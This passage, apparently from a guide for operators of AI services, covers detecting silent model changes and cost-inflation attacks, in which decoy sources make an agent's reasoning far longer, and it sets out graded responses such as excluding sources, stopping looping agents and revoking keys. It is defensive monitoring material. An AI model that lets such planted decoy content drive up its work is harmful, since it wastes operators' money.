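A provider may also change a model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) monitored 53 commercial model services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per service per year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services hourly for more than four months, using a method that costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. These tests detect changes in a model's output, which may not affect its token use. An operator can check token use separately by sending the model the same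 questions every day. If the cost of answering them rises along with the operator's total costs, customers are probably not the cause.

Removing a suspicious source and rerunning the task is also a good test, as long as the operator allows for normal variation. A decoy that makes the reasoning ten times as long should be noticeable after a few runs. A 30% increase would take many more runs to detect, because ordinary runs of the same task can differ by a factor of two.

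### Matching the response to the evidence

When most alarms may be false, the first response should do little harm to an honest customer. Stronger evidence or losses that grow faster can justify stronger action.

| Evidence | Response | Effect if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One unusual measure | Record more detail and keep watching | None for the customer |
| Several unusual measures of different kinds | Lower the effort level or ask for approval before long tasks | Weaker or slower answers |
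| Many expensive requests share one source | Summarise or exclude that source | Some answers may lose information |
| An agent repeats itself without progress | Stop it and save the completed work | Someone has to restart the task |
| Unknown use of an API key | Revoke the key | The service stops until it has a new key |

Summarising earlier tool results is often safer than deleting them. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods with two providers on 12 tasks that needed information from earlier steps. Agents completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other when software replaced the results with short summaries of the facts, but only two with each when it deleted them. The summaries came from fixed rules, so they required no extra model calls.

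After an attack, the operator should exclude the affected days from the detector's baseline. Otherwise the higher costs raise the baseline, and a second attack of the same size may not set off an alarm.

Acting before the investigation is complete is most justified when a key may have been stolen, because thieves can spend thousands of dollars within minutes. Replacing a key that turns out to be safe usually causes only a short interruption.
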